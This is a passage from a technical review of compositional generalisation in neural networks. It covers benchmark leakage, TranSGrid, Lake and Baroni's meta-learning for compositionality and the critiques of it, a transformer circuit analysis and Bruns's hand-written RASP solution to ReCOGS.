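The RLM as a whole generalises compositionally, but the code combines the parts. Zhang and colleagues describe this as decomposition at the level of text rather than inside the network. The main model still has to write a suitable program, which it learned to do from short tasks. Most of these tests resemble SCAN's length split more than its "jump" split, since the long tasks are larger versions of familiar ones.

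### Combinations that pretraining has already covered

Text from the web often has "hedgehog" as an object, so COGS does not test a model trained on much of the web on a new combination. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this combination leakage. This leakage also makes comparisons with networks trained from scratch unfair, because the combination is new to them.

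*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) tests how much this matters by replacing words in the benchmarks with words that the models had not seen in pretraining. Scores dropped drastically only for the pretrained models, so part of the advantage of pretraining comes from knowing the particular words. The drop may overstate the leakage, though, because a pretrained model also has to fit each unfamiliar word into a vocabulary it has already learned.

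Leakage cannot be the whole explanation. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining only on languages other than English, or only on programming code, significantly improved results on SCAN and COGS. Such data should contain few of the held-out English combinations. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the results worse, so the benefit depends on some similarity between the pretraining data and the task data.

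Drozdov and colleagues also doubt that their model had memorised test answers, because it did worse when they gave it the examples without splitting the problem. This is a reasonable argument against memorised formulas, but the model's training data could still have contained the same combinations of words in ordinary text.

### What the tests leave out

Even a test free of leakage may be too simple. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) identify three common simplifications. First, the parts hardly affect one another, as when "twice" repeats any action in the same way. Second, many tests measure generalisation mainly by length. Third, the input already specifies the actions, so the network only has to interpret it.

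Qi and colleagues' own task, TranSGrid, gives the network two 6 × 6 boards of digits and asks for a sequence of moves that turns the first into the second. The moves shift or swap rows and columns or rotate small blocks, so a later move can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one. They trained transformers on 30 million examples with one to nine moves. The largest model solved 79.6% of a control set but only 55.3% of the TranSGrid problems, which include combinations of moves whose effects partly cancel. On the hardest third, with 9 to 12 moves, it solved 15.8%.

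The gap remained for problems no longer than those in training, so length was not the only cause. Accuracy returned to about the level of the control set when the researchers limited how the moves interact, and also when they kept the interactions but gave the network every move except the last.

These variants are good evidence that SCAN-like tests omit something difficult, but the difficulty may not be systematicity. Such a board has 86 different moves, so someone who understood every one could still fail to find the right sequence of ten. The control set also comes from the same generator as the training data, while the TranSGrid problems contain a deliberately different mixture of moves.

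Xu and colleagues show a language model all the examples, holding out no combinations, and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. Each input is a string of four letters, with two possible letters in each place, and each output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter determines four cells of the grid.

A compositional program needs a rule for each of the eight possible letters. Every rule connects one letter to four cells, so it has size 5 and the total is 40. A program that simply lists all 16 examples connects four letters to 16 cells each time, for a total of 16 × 20 = 320. Xu and colleagues add 20 for every example the program gets wrong and convert the total size L, limited to the range from 40 to 320, into a score:

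$$C = 100 \cdot \frac{320 - L}{320 - 40}$$

A program of size 40 with two wrong answers has L = 80 and scores about 86. These are the average scores of three models for different ways of assigning cells to letters:

| Model | Each letter sets a row | Each letter sets a column | Each letter sets four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
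| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The ideal program is equally short in all three cases. The models probably did better with rows because the four cells of a row are next to each other in the text. In the random case, o3-mini's programs were almost always correct but listed nearly every example separately. A conventional accuracy score would not distinguish such a list from a set of general rules. GPT-4o's programs for rows were short but got almost every example wrong.

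The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores may be out of date. Another weakness of the method is that listing the examples is a correct solution, and a model might choose it as the safest one even if it had noticed the pattern. A model that can write a program expressing the rule may also still make mistakes when it has to apply the rule itself.

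## Meta-learning for compositionality and the dispute over its results

In SCAN and COGS, each word keeps the same meaning throughout training, so a network gets little practice in learning a new word and combining it with others. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) introduced meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), a training method that consists almost entirely of such practice. They trained a standard transformer on thousands of small invented languages, giving it only a few examples of each. They wrote that MLC successfully addresses Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Critics have since retested the trained models and found gaps similar to those Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

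### One invented language

Each language has four words for colours and three words for rules that repeat or rearrange colours. Lake and Baroni used the following rules to test both people and networks, and changed the words and colours from one test to the next:

| Word | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| dax, fep, blicket, gazzer | yellow, red, pink, green | one word, one colour |
| wif | "thrice" | u wif → u u u |
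| zup | "surround" | u zup v → u v u |
| kiki | "after" | x kiki y → y x |

Here u and v stand for single colour words, while x and y can be whole phrases. The learner never sees the rules, only 14 study examples. These are the four colour words alone, two examples of each rule and four longer phrases. Five of them are:

| Phrase | Output |
|---|---|
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
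| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | pink red yellow red |

The last example also shows which rule applies first. If "zup" applied to everything after it, the output would be red pink yellow red. The actual output begins with pink, so "kiki" must divide the phrase into "fep zup dax" and "blicket".

"Gazzer" appears only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, so any phrase that combines it with other words is a held-out combination. A learner who has worked out the rules can interpret "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif" in four steps:

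1. Divide the phrase at "kiki" into "gazzer zup fep" and "dax wif".
2. Interpret "gazzer zup fep" as green red green.
3. Interpret "dax wif" as yellow yellow yellow.
4. Swap the two results, which gives yellow yellow yellow green red green.

This output has six colours, whereas no study example has more than four.

### Training on thousands of languages

Lake and Baroni generated 100,000 training episodes, each with its own random language. In each episode, the network receives a query together with all the study examples as one long input and has to output the right colours. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise

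$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, S)\big]$$

Here S is the set of study examples, x is a query and y is its target output. "Dax" may mean yellow in one episode and stand for a rule in the next, so the weights cannot store its meaning and the network has to infer it from S each time. During testing the weights stay fixed, so the network can learn a new language only from the study examples.

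Training also uses each study example as a query, which teaches the network to find and copy an answer already in its input. Willkomm and colleagues retrained the model without this copying practice, and its accuracy on new queries fell from 95% to 69%.

The random languages have limits that matter for the dispute. A rule takes one or two arguments, and the rule's word always comes directly after the first argument. The rule's output contains its arguments between two and eight times in total, so no rule in training repeats a colour once or nine times. Phrases and outputs have at most eight symbols.

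### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. Participants studied each rule separately before seeing all 14 examples together. They practised reproducing study examples with feedback, and the examples stayed on the screen during the test. Their answers followed the rules exactly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the output was longer than any they had studied. These figures exclude answers from stages in which a participant failed to reproduce the examples.

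People's mistakes followed patterns. In 24.4% of them, people translated each word into one colour, for example by answering "gazzer wif" with green and some second colour, as if "wif" were a colour word. In 23.3% of the errors on phrases with "kiki", people kept the colours in the order of the words, for example by answering "fep kiki gazzer" with red green instead of green red.

Another 29 people guessed the meanings of seven phrases without any examples. Seventeen of the 29 people gave answers that fitted three preferences at once: one colour per word, colours in the order of the words, and a different meaning for every phrase.

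Lake and Baroni trained several versions of MLC to see which best predicted people's answers. The accuracy column below gives the average over repeated training runs on the test that people took. The last column gives the log-likelihood of people's answers under each model, using the best run of each MLC version. Values closer to zero mean better predictions:

| Model | Training targets | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
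|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without meta-learning | the 14 study examples only | 0% | −1,264.7 |
| MLC (algebraic only) | correct answers | 93.6% | −496.9 |
| MLC | 80% correct answers, 20% human-like errors | 92.9% | −358.1 |
| MLC (joint) | as MLC, plus people's answers to the guessing task | 96.8% | −349.2 |
| Symbolic rules with random lapses | none; the rules are built in | – | −538.8 |
| Symbolic rules with human-like errors | none; the rules are built in | – | −357.2 |

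The best MLC run answered every query correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, 82.4% were correct, close to the human figure. Queries that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the model (r = 0.788 over ten queries).

Meta-learning clearly made a large difference. The same architecture scored 0% in all ten runs when it trained only on the study examples, and pretraining it on all the episodes, with the study examples left out of its input, did not help. The model's humanlike errors are weaker evidence, because Lake and Baroni deliberately added such errors to the training data at roughly the human rate. Half of the added errors were one-to-one translations, which made up 56.3% of the model's errors but 24.4% of people's, so in this respect the model resembles its training data more than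 it resembles people.

The comparison also does not favour a network over a system of rules. With the same human-like errors added, the symbolic model predicted people's answers as well as MLC did. MLC did much better on the guessing task (−693.1 against −1,008.5), but it had trained on other participants' guesses for that task, while the symbolic model had only the three built-in preferences.

### New phrases in the same language

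Goodale and Mascarenhas examined the best algebraic-only model, which they took to be the one described as "perfectly systematic". They kept the rules and study examples from the human experiment and used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 new queries. They tested the model on each query with every assignment of words and colours. The model was always right on 51 queries, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

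The 24 mixed results are the clearest failures of systematicity. The model got each of these queries right with some arbitrary words and colours and wrong with others, although the structure stayed the same. Queries that the model always got wrong are less clear failures, because the model could, for example, have divided the phrase in a consistent but unintended way.

Goodale and Mascarenhas looked closely at one query, which in the language above is "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". They presented the study examples first in a fixed order and then in shuffled orders:

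| Answer | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| green green green yellow green yellow (correct) | 46% | 64% |
| yellow green green green green yellow (second reading) | 24% | 22% |
| wrong on either reading | 30% | 14% |

The second reading applies "zup" to everything after it. If answers that follow this reading count as correct, accuracy is 70% with the fixed order and 86% with shuffled orders. But the study example "fep zup dax kiki blicket" rules this reading out, so the stricter figures of 46% and 64% are fairer.

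Lake suggested the shuffling to Goodale and Mascarenhas by email, to check whether one unlucky order of the examples had caused the failure. Shuffling raised accuracy considerably, so the order was part of the problem. However, a learner that had worked out the rules would do equally well with the examples in any order, so the improvement is also evidence that the model had not fully worked them out.

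Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that, in the same languages, the model correctly answered a very similar query from the original test, "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". But the only colour in that query is green, so the answer is six greens on either reading. A better comparison is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif", which has the same structure and three different colours. It was also in the original test, so any model with a perfect score there must have answered it correctly. A model that answers this query correctly but often fails on the new query has the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase-book learner would have.

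Accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only by itself in the study examples. With the fixed order, the model answered the query correctly 62% of the time when that colour was green, but only 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the order raised accuracy for yellow to 41%, compared with 60% to 76% for the other colours. The colours are interchangeable symbols in this task, and training assigned them to words at random, so nothing in the rules makes yellow harder.

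### Rules outside the training range

Lake and Baroni had tested whether MLC could learn new rules. They found 26 rules that did not occur in any training episode, such as one that turns u and v into v v v u v v v u. All three main versions of MLC applied them with over 99% accuracy. These rules were new arrangements of two items in eight places, so they stayed within the limits of training.

Goodale and Mascarenhas went beyond those limits by replacing "thrice" with rules that repeat a colour a different number of times. The model could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, although accuracy fell as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times, and it failed even to copy study examples of these rules, when the correct answer was in its input.

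Willkomm and colleagues found a reason why their retrained models fail on nine-symbol answers. When given the first eight symbols of a longer correct answer, the models stopped there with a probability of at least 98%. They had never been trained to produce a ninth symbol and seem to have learned a fixed limit. Length cannot explain why the models also fail when the correct answer is a single colour. In training, only a colour word by itself produces a single colour, and when a rule should produce one colour, the retrained models mostly gave two.

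Models can also fail on output lengths within the training range. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new model without any rules that produce four items, it did not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training included rules with shorter and longer outputs. They expect that people would learn this rule easily.

The failures at one and nine, which are outside the training range, confirm a limit that Lake and Baroni had already stated. They wrote that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that it will not by itself let a standard network handle episodes that differ from them. The failures still count against the claim to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because a learner with a general notion of repetition would not have such limits.

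Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that MLC is closer to ordinary pretraining than to meta-learning. In an older method, model-agnostic meta-learning, the network keeps adjusting its weights on each new task, so it can learn symbols absent from its earlier training. An MLC model has fixed weights and a fixed vocabulary during testing. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the model cannot output new symbols and suggest adding a mechanism that copies them from the study examples.

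### Gaps in the original test episodes

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check their models during training. Ignoring the choice of words and colours, they found that 179 of them used a three-rule combination that had already appeared in training. A model could therefore do well by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out what each word stands for.

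This changes what an accuracy of about 95% on these episodes means, although the model still has to identify the rules from a few examples. Willkomm and colleagues found that most of the queries are also easy. Their retrained transformer scored over 99% on queries that use no rule, but 74% on those whose main rule joins two phrases of any length, as "kiki" does.

Woydt and colleagues sampled ten answers to every query and examined the episodes with the lowest scores. In the worst one, only 41% of answers were correct. Its language had one word for "twice" and another for "thrice". Several study examples showed "thrice", but only one showed "twice". It had the form "red thrice twice", and its output was six reds. Since "thrice" gives three reds, "twice" must double them, because a second "thrice" would give nine. The model still often treated "twice" as "thrice".

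This was the worst of 200 episodes, so it does not show the model's typical accuracy. However, several models failed on it. Willkomm and colleagues later found accuracies of 37% to 42% on the same episode for all three models that Lake and Baroni had released and for two that they had trained themselves. One of the released models had trained only on correct answers, so the deliberate errors in the other models' training do not explain the failure.

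Woydt and colleagues think the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. A learner that consistently divides phrases in an unintended way is applying a wrong rule systematically, whereas one that changes its interpretation when only the colours change is not applying a rule at all. They argue that a successful system should consistently avoid the second kind of error, which Goodale and Mascarenhas found in 24 of their 100 queries.

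Woydt and colleagues propose letting a model form a hypothesis about the rules, check it against the study examples and correct it before answering. Such a check would have caught the mistake with "twice", because the hypothesis predicts nine reds where the example has six. An MLC model answers without these steps. Woydt and colleagues see language models that reason in several steps as progress, but they also argue that a network needs symbolic representations to apply rules consistently.

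### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

Lake and Baroni's stated limits cannot explain the most telling result from Willkomm and colleagues. It involves two rules. One reverses the order of its arguments, like "after", and the other, which we can call "then", keeps the order. The study examples demonstrated both rules and how to combine them, and the models could reproduce all of these examples.

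Suppose the query is "red after blue then green after pink", in a language where "after" divides a phrase before "then" does. The parts are "red", "blue then green" and "pink", so the correct answer is pink blue green red. The retrained transformer answered every query of this form incorrectly. About 80% of its answers would be correct if "then" also meant "after", which here would give pink green blue red.

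The researchers then split the phrase into two queries, one for the inner part and one for the outer step, and supplied the correct inner result for the second. The transformer answered both correctly in 98.8% of cases. It also correctly answered every query of the same length that used "after" three times. The released algebraic-only model showed the same pattern.

All the rules and lengths in this test were within the training range, and the model could handle each part. The most likely defence is that training included too few such combinations, since 76.5% of training queries applied at most one rule. More training on them might well fix this failure. Willkomm and colleagues reply that this would teach the model one more structure, rather than the ability to derive the answer from the parts.

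In another test, a colour word stood for two colours, such as "dax" for blue yellow, and appeared only in longer phrases. The models often reproduced those phrases correctly but answered "dax" alone with a single colour. Lake and Baroni would not expect success here, because training includes no words of this kind. Even so, no single meaning of "dax" fits both the answers to the phrases and the answer to the word alone.

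More study examples did not always help either. A model trained with 15 examples per episode reached 88% accuracy on new queries when given 25 examples, but 41% when given 40. With 40 examples, the input was much longer than in training, and the added length probably hurt accuracy more than the extra information helped.

### Whether the challenge concerns behaviour or its explanation

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but asked what would make systematic behaviour the normal outcome. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that Lake and Baroni report only behaviour, and identify nothing in their method that guarantees systematic answers or explains them when they occur. Even if the network matched people perfectly, Fodor and Pylyshyn's question would therefore remain unanswered.

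Supporters of MLC can reply that the training itself is an explanation. Irie and Lake (2024) set out this position most fully in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, though they were not replying to the critics. Ordinary training rewards a network for correct answers on a fixed task, but does not directly reward it for handling new combinations. MLC does so in every episode, so training corrects the network's errors on new combinations. Irie and Lake apply the same idea to other weaknesses of neural networks, such as forgetting old tasks while learning new ones.

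They suggest that people may become systematic in a similar way, because children often have to learn new words quickly and use them immediately in new sentences. Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) also explore this possibility in *Is human compositionality meta-learned?* Irie and Lake admit they know of no successful model trained on the kind and amount of experience a child has.

This explains why MLC networks are more systematic than ordinary ones. It differs from the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, because a grammar covers every combination its rules allow, practised or not, while practice explains success only as far as its effects extend. Irie and Lake accept this limit, writing that a network trained to combine parts in one kind of problem will probably not do so in a very different kind.

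*Compositional-ARC* (2025) applies MLC beyond invented languages, to puzzles about transforming shapes on a grid. But according to Willkomm and colleagues, accuracy on combinations of three transformations in that study fell from 87% to 21% when training no longer included combinations of two. The networks apparently needed training on pairs of transformations as well as on single ones.

Large language models may also help test whether broad practice is enough, because web text contains many passages that introduce a new term and then use it. Lake and Baroni gave GPT-4 the test that people had taken. It scored 58% when the examples were in order of length and it answered all the queries together, but 14% when the order was random. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite the 58% as evidence that broad practice is not enough. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, so this result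 is now weak evidence about what broad practice can achieve.

### Competence, performance and the missing human data

Lake and Baroni aimed for human-like systematicity, a different standard from Fodor and Pylyshyn's. Their human participants gave the wrong answer about one time in five. If people are not perfectly systematic, it seems unfair to require a network to be.

The usual answer distinguishes competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A person can know a language well and still misinterpret a sentence because they are tired or distracted, so such lapses do not show that they lack the rule. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of someone who might react differently to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" after a bad experience with a man called Bill.

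The network's errors are hard to excuse in this way. When it always gives its most probable answer, the same input produces the same output, so there are no lapses of attention. It also seems unlikely that the network has learned the rules but is too small to carry them out, because Willkomm and colleagues found that doubling the width of the transformer's layers from 128 to 256 raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. Limited memory cannot explain why a model can repeat a colour five times but not once. Goodale and Mascarenhas found the gaps in the algebraic-only version, which is the natural candidate for a model of competence because it never trained on human-like errors.

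The critics have not shown that people would do better on their new items. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not run their queries on people, and Willkomm and colleagues say that human performance on their tests of new rules and combined rules is unknown. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not share the model's failures, and argue that Lake and Baroni should have tested more widely before declaring the challenge met. That argument is reasonable, since the human experiment covered only one set of three rules and a few complex phrases. But without human data, the new failures are evidence against the claim that MLC is systematic, not yet against the claim that it is human-like.

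Some evidence suggests that people extend rules very consistently. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people extended a new verb from active to passive sentences almost without exception, even without explicit evidence about its meaning. Language models did not generalise the same way. However, the participants already knew how English passives work, whereas people taking Lake and Baroni's test have only just seen the word "kiki".

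Lake and Baroni themselves found one difference between MLC and people. In an experiment with 22 participants, they tested the preference for giving a new word a new meaning. People followed it in 68.2% of their answers and relaxed it when they saw examples that contradicted it or had more colours to choose from. The joint version of MLC followed it in 98% of cases, whatever the circumstances. The model was at a disadvantage because it had no proper way to take account of the available colours. A version trained on these participants' answers followed the preference in 68.6% of cases, and Lake and Baroni conclude that MLC has to train on the kinds of generalisation it will later need.

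An experiment with phrases like "red after blue then green after pink" would separate the two standards. If people interpret the whole phrase about as reliably as its parts, MLC differs from them on a task within its own training range. If people, like MLC, tend to treat "then" as "after", MLC's error would make it a better model of human performance, but MLC would still not explain how people get from the parts to the whole.

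## A circuit for compositional generalisation in a small transformer

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) worked out in *Circuit explained* how a small transformer combines the parts of a phrase into a whole, which its accuracy on new phrases does not reveal. The transformer was trained on a simplified form of MLC, the method Lake had developed with Baroni. Tang and colleagues identified a circuit, a group of components that together produce the answer, and described the procedure it follows. They then edited the network's activations to see whether its behaviour changed as it should if their description was correct.

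### The task

Each episode gives the network a question and some study examples in one prompt. This is a short version of one:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | A S B |
| Colours | A = red, B = blue, D = pink |
| Example of the rule S | B S D = pink blue pink |

In the example, the colour of the symbol after S comes first and last, and the colour of the symbol before S comes in the middle. The correct answer to "A S B" is therefore blue red blue. B comes before S in the example but after it in the question, so a network that always put blue in the middle would get this wrong.

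The symbols change meaning from one episode to the next. Each episode defines three or four colour symbols and two to four rules. A rule takes one or two colour symbols and produces two to five colours. Each question uses only one rule, so rules are never nested as they could be with "kiki" in Lake and Baroni's languages.

The transformer has two encoder layers, which process the prompt, and two decoder layers, which generate the answer one colour at a time. After training on 10,000 episodes, it answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly. An earlier version of the study, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025), reported 98%.

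The test episodes were new combinations of rules, symbols and colours, but nearly all of the rules had probably appeared in training, since there are only 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 ways to arrange two symbols into an output of two to five colours. The circuit doesn't seem to work by recognising each of the 60 rules, although the network could in principle have learned to do so.

### The procedure in plain steps

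Tang and colleagues summarise the circuit as a short program. For the question above, it does the following:

1. Number the places in the example. In "B S D", B is in place 1 and D is in place 3.
2. Rewrite the example's output as places. Pink, blue and pink come from D, B and D, so the output becomes 3, 1, 3.
3. Number the places in the question. In "A S B", A is in place 1 and B is in place 3.
4. Go through the list 3, 1, 3 and output the colour of the symbol in each of those places in the question. This gives blue red blue.

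The first two steps, which the researchers call unbinding, separate the rule from the symbols in the example. The third step, which they call rebinding, attaches the places to new symbols.

### How attention heads carry it out

An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information between positions in a sequence. For each token it computes a vector called a query, compares it with a vector called a key from every available token, and copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. The weight that token i gives to token j is

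$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here q is a query, k is a key and d is their length, which is 16 in this network. Each layer has eight heads. Tang and colleagues assign the main roles to six of them:

| Head | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive-retrieval | copies the position of a symbol to the colour it produced in the rule's example | the first "pink" receives the position of D |
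| Function-retrieval | copies the position of the rule's symbol to the same colour | the first "pink" receives the position of S |
| Question-broadcast | copies a symbol's place in the question to the same symbol elsewhere in the prompt | the B in "B = blue" receives "place 3" |
| Primitive-pairing | copies this place from the symbol to its colour | "blue" receives "place 3" |
| Scanner | reads the output of the rule's example, one colour at a time | it starts with the first "pink" and obtains "place 3" |
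| Output | finds the colour with the matching place and copies it to the answer | "place 3" matches "blue", so the answer begins with blue |

The scanner then moves to "blue" in the example, which came from place 1, and the output head finds "red". The third step gives "blue" again.

The circuit needs both retrieval heads because a token's position in the whole prompt is not enough to identify its role in the rule. For example, if D is token 19, it could be before or after the rule's symbol, but if S is also known to be token 18, D comes directly after it and must be in place 3. The researchers suggest that the network compares the two positions in this way.

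The output head attends by matching places, then copies the colour at the matching place. Suppose that q · k/√d is 4 when the places match and 0 when they do not, and that "red" and "blue" are the only candidates. If "blue" is at place 3, a query that contains "place 3" gives it a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 98%.

It is less clear how the network finds the right example when the prompt defines several rules. In one prompt that Tang and colleagues show, the scanner attended to the first colours of what appear to be three examples at once. The question-broadcast head also links the S in the example to the S in the question, so the function-retrieval head could pass on a signal that marks the right rule, but the researchers do not trace this step.

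### Removing heads and swapping places

Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, looking first for the head that contributed most to the correct colour and then for the heads that supplied its information. They removed a head's contribution by replacing it with its average value.

They ran this test in two ways because each can miss heads that matter. Removing one head at a time has no effect when another head supplies the same information, so they also kept one head at a time and removed the rest. That second version fails when a step needs different information from two heads, which the first version can detect. They did not train a mask, so their search could not create a new mechanism through optimisation, which is a risk with the mask-based subnetworks discussed earlier.

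For the first three colours of an answer, the output head gave its highest weight to the correct next colour more than 90% of the time. After that, two similar heads partly made up for its mistakes. The ablations also supported the proposed flow of information:

- Removing the question-broadcast head and a similar head erased the information about places from the output of the primitive-pairing head.
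- Removing either retrieval head disrupted the information about places in the scanner's output. Keeping only these two encoder heads preserved it.
- Removing the scanner and two similar heads erased this information from the output head's queries.

Removing any single head, in the circuit or not, did not significantly reduce the network's accuracy. Several heads can perform each step, so this test does not distinguish the circuit's heads from the others. The ablations are good evidence about where information travels, but weaker evidence about how much the answers depend on this route.

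A more specific test swapped the places of A and B in the question-broadcast head, so that "red" carried "place 3" and "blue" carried "place 1". The output head's queries stayed the same. If the output head matches places, it should now attend to "red" where it had attended to "blue", and it did. Randomly shuffling the position information did not produce this systematic change, so damage to the network alone does not explain the effect.

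The swap affected the final answers less, lowering accuracy from 94% to 76%. The scores of the swapped colours rose, and those of the correct colours fell. If this route alone determined the answer, blue red blue would have become red blue red, and accuracy on questions with two colour symbols would have been close to zero. The other heads evidently preserved most of the correct answers.

The researchers found a similar circuit in a second transformer, which had three encoder and three decoder layers with four heads per layer. Its task used rules that took up to five symbols and answers of up to 16 colours. The model reached 96.0% accuracy, and all the important heads reappeared, although one head performed both primitive-retrieval and primitive-pairing. The mechanism is therefore not specific to one training run, but both networks are small and learned the same kind of task.

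### What the mechanism explains

A test on held-out combinations can only show whether a network gets those combinations right. The circuit gives a reason to expect success on others too. The output head matches places, so the same steps work whichever colour fills a place, and a network that uses them to answer "A S B" can use them to answer "B S A". Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for this kind of explanation, in which one mechanism produces both abilities.

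It also fits Tang and colleagues' view that a network could implement a symbolic system. They compare the places to roles in symbolic theories, and the colours to the fillers of those roles. In "John saw Mary", the roles are the one who sees and the one who is seen, and John could fill either.

The network does not seem to have separate representations of the rules. Earlier studies of language models had found function vectors, which are activations that represent an operation regardless of its inputs. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the rule from activations throughout the network, but the probes did no better than chance. The network apparently reads the rule from its example each time instead of storing something like "second, first, second" in one vector. However, the linear probes could have missed a nonlinear code.

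The mechanism generalises across colours but depends on the form of the question. Moving the rule's symbol to the front, as in "S A B", reduced accuracy to chance. The symbol always came second in training, and the network had learned to rely on that, so it is not fully systematic.

The program also does not explain the network's mistakes, because it always gives the right answer when carried out correctly, while the network is wrong 6% of the time. The analysis covered only attention heads. It left out the layers that process each token separately because earlier work had found those layers less relevant to similar tasks. It would help to know whether the errors depend on particular colours, as Goodale and Mascarenhas found for a larger MLC model.

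Tang and colleagues leave open whether large language models contain similar circuits. Their results also do not explain why training produced this one. A transformer's design does not guarantee it, so the original question of what makes systematic behaviour the normal outcome remains unanswered.

### Writing a solution by hand

Bruns started with a program for a transformer to run, written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. For example, "select" specifies which tokens attend to which others, and "aggregate" combines their information. Because RASP programs can in principle be compiled into transformer weights, a working program shows that a transformer can represent the solution. Bruns ran this program in an interpreter, not as a compiled network.

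The task was a version of ReCOGS that has the same sentences as COGS but simpler formulas. Bruns warns against assuming that the results also hold for COGS itself. The program works roughly as follows:

1. Look up each word's possible types, such as common noun or preposition.
2. Compare the sentence with 19 fixed patterns, such as a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase.
3. When deciding who did what, ignore any noun phrase that directly follows a preposition. In "The baby beside a valve painted the cake", this rules out the valve as the painter.
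4. Write the formula one symbol at a time, checking what is already there to decide what comes next.

The program was 100% accurate on 3,000 sentences of familiar types. On the three kinds of new structure, it did much better than small transformers trained from scratch:

| New structure | Hand-written program | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase moved from object to subject | 92.2% | 19.7% |
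| More nested phrases | 100% | 40.2% |
| More nested clauses | 100% | 52.4% |

Bruns attributes the program's errors on moved phrases to a programming mistake, not to a limit of the approach. The comparison with the trained transformers is unequal in one respect, because Bruns gave the program its word types and patterns, while the networks had to learn everything from examples.

The program handles nested phrases by adding them to the formula one after another. It has no rule that combines "the baby beside a valve" into a single noun phrase, and it doesn't build a tree of the sentence. A network could therefore score very well on this benchmark using a short list of sentence patterns and a few general rules, without representing the grammar that generated the sentences.

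Researchers have also written a program that solves SCAN, described in *ALTA* (2024). It parses a command into a tree, then reads the actions from the tree. The program compiles into a transformer encoder with 13 attention heads. According to the paper, no transformer had by then been shown to solve SCAN's harder tests reliably without a symbolic system to break up the commands or generate extra training data.

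### Predicting what training finds instead

Bruns used the program to predict how trained transformers would fail. Without its third step, the program would take the noun nearest to the verb as the one performing the action. In the sentence about the baby, it would identify the valve as the one painting, and a trained transformer made the same mistake.

To test the prediction more widely, Bruns trained ten transformers and examined their answers to sentences with a phrase attached to the subject. The analysis covered only sentences with one verb that came after the noun performing the action, and only answers with a single wrong relationship. Of 767 such errors, 765 concerned who performed the action, and in 740 of those 765 (96.7%) the network had chosen the noun nearest to the verb.

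Sentences with two prepositional phrases provide a sharper test because they contain more wrong nouns. In "A girl on the stool on the table drew a frog", the network could mistakenly select the stool or the table. In all 22 errors of this type that Bruns found, the network selected the noun nearest the verb, which is the table in this example.

These results are strong evidence for the predicted mistake, but they cover only a small part of the failures. Ten networks that each get about 80% of 1,000 sentences wrong produce roughly 8,000 wrong answers. Bruns does not explain the common cases where an answer contains several errors.

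The program also predicted difficulty with a different structure. Bruns took sentences such as "Liam gave the monkey a chalk in the container" and moved the final phrase to just after "the monkey". The trained transformers averaged 13% on the changed sentences, although results varied widely between training runs.

Adding these sentences to the training data did not significantly improve performance on phrases attached to subjects, which reached 22%. A network that had learned to ignore nouns after prepositions in general should have improved on both. Kumon and Yanaka found that training on one kind of modifier helped with another, but both kinds modified the same part of the sentence. Using three or four layers instead of two did not help with subjects either.

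The training data probably explains the mistake. It contains no phrases attached to subjects, so the nearest noun before an active verb is the correct choice. This shortcut causes no training errors that would push the model towards the more general rule, even though a transformer can represent both.

The same gap between what a network can represent and what it learns appears in parity, the much simpler task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. Bruns cites researchers who constructed a transformer that solves parity but could not get one to learn it through ordinary training. Other researchers made parity and the addition of long numbers learnable by changing how the tasks were written. For addition, they marked which digits belong together and put the last digits first, so the network could compute each carry before using it.

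## Image models: training data, geometry and unseen combinations

Bruns's transformers learned a shortcut because their training data contained no counterexamples. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) systematically varied the training data of image models and measured how the models' embeddings changed. They looked for linear factorisation, which means that an embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each concept value in the picture. Net2Vec's arithmetic with readout weights, such as "grass + blue − green", did not test this property directly.

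### Embeddings as sums

With two concepts, colour and shape, linear factorisation means that

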